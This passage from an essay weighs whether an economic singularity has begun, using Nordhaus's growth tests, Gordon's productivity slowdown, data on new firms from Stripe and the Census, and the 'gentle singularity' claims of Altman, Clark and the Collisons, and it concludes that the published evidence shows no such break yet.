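The two tests that passed imply distant dates. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. At its recent rate of increase, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century. The 2100 estimate depends on which years are used to calculate the rate. Since 1990 capital's share has risen by only about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take some 200 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

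The extrapolation is the weakest part of the paper. Anyone who expects a break expects the trends to change, so they can't rely on a date that assumes the trends will continue. The elasticity matters far more. In a standard version of Nordhaus's model with his elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker must grow nearly 8,000-fold to raise capital's share from 40% to 80%. With an elasticity of 2, it needs to grow only 36-fold. Nordhaus's first test couldn't pin down the elasticity, and AI might change it. In his example, cutting an aeroplane's pilots from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting them from one to none makes it infinite. We can't use data from an economy in which machines always needed a person somewhere to determine how the economy would behave once machines no longer need anyone.

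The tests are therefore more useful for checking regularly whether a singularity has begun than for forecasting one, which is largely how Nordhaus meant them. They show that no economic singularity was under way when his data ended, between 2012 and 2015.

### Gordon's slowdown and the figures since

The second test rests partly on the work of Robert Gordon, an economist who argues that growth has slowed because fundamental inventions have become rarer. Electric light and running water transformed daily life, but a country can introduce them only once. Nordhaus plots Gordon's decade-by-decade estimates of American productivity growth beside a series of his own. In both, growth rises from the late nineteenth century, peaks in the 1950s and is much slower after 1970. Between 2000 and 2014 productivity grew by 1.0% a year, even though most Americans got broadband and smartphones in that period.

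This is strong evidence against the view that faster computers automatically speed up the economy. It is less informative about AI that can do research. Clark accepts much of Gordon's premise. He told the IMF that for half a century countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher produced less, and he thinks AI will reverse this. So he and Gordon disagree mainly about what comes next, which Gordon's historical data can't settle.

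Growth in total output has so far been nowhere near Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year. The American economy produced about $18 trillion in 2015 and nearly $31 trillion by the time of Clark's lecture, which is growth of a little over 5% a year, about half of it inflation. Asianet Newsable reports in *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* that Anthropic's economists modelled a "singularity-esque" case in which American output reaches $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted that this sounds absurd, but it amounts to growth of just over 9% a year, still well below Nordhaus's threshold.

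The Collisons' evidence is about new firms. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for starting companies, had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. The typical new customer of 2026 was also earning 50% more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Something has clearly changed for Stripe, but its customers are not a fair sample of the economy, and Stripe says innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Some of the increase may also come from firms that would otherwise have used a competitor.

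Census data suggest a more modest change. In an analysis that Kahn cites, the number of one-person firms has risen 20% since 2025, while larger firms have formed at about the same rate as before. AI may be letting one person do the work of several, but the rise could also come from people who lost their jobs and became consultants, which would add firms without adding output. Applications to start a business in the United States also rose by about half between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, and no new era of growth followed. *The silicon god delusion* mocks the letter's "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". That is a little harsh, since the founders called their own term fuzzy, but eight months of data on new firms can't establish a phase change in the economy.

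Ordinary growth could also fulfill the letter's long-run hope. Stripe finds it useful to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times today's. The economy would reach that size in 78 years at 3% annual growth, without any break, and in less than 13 years at Nordhaus's 20%.

### What is left if the change is gentle

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats Altman's title as an attempt to reassure readers that the change will be big but manageable. The blogger known as thezvi objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that things will not be fine by default. Safety is a separate question from speed, and a slow change can still end badly, particularly if each step looks too small to be worth stopping.

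Gradual change is compatible with much of the original idea. Vinge's soft takeoff, in which people argue about when it began, is a fair description of 2026. Farming spread over thousands of years, and historians still call it a revolution. If machines pass human intelligence over the next twenty years, then however that feels at the time, people looking back from the year 3000 will probably see a sharp break.

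The case that we have reached the limit on prediction is much weaker. After declaring that we were past the event horizon, Altman predicted that AI systems would produce novel scientific insights in 2026 and that robots would do real-world tasks in 2027. The first prediction has held up well. If people can make accurate dated forecasts from beyond the horizon, it isn't a horizon in Vinge's sense.

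Perhaps Altman meant the other property of an event horizon, that nothing that crosses it can come back. But the speakers don't act as though they believe we have passed a point of no return. Altman said on the podcast that "the curve can go one way or another". Clark told his audience that AI was still under human control and that governments had a few years left to set rules.

A gentle singularity also has no natural starting date, for the same reason that Kurzweil's curve has no real "knee". The Collisons chose January 1, 2026, but they could have chosen the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or some date in 2028. No particular event would show that such a process hasn't begun, so the claim that it has can be tested only against a threshold, such as growth of 20% a year or a self-sustaining feedback loop. By those two standards, the published evidence indicates that it has not begun yet.
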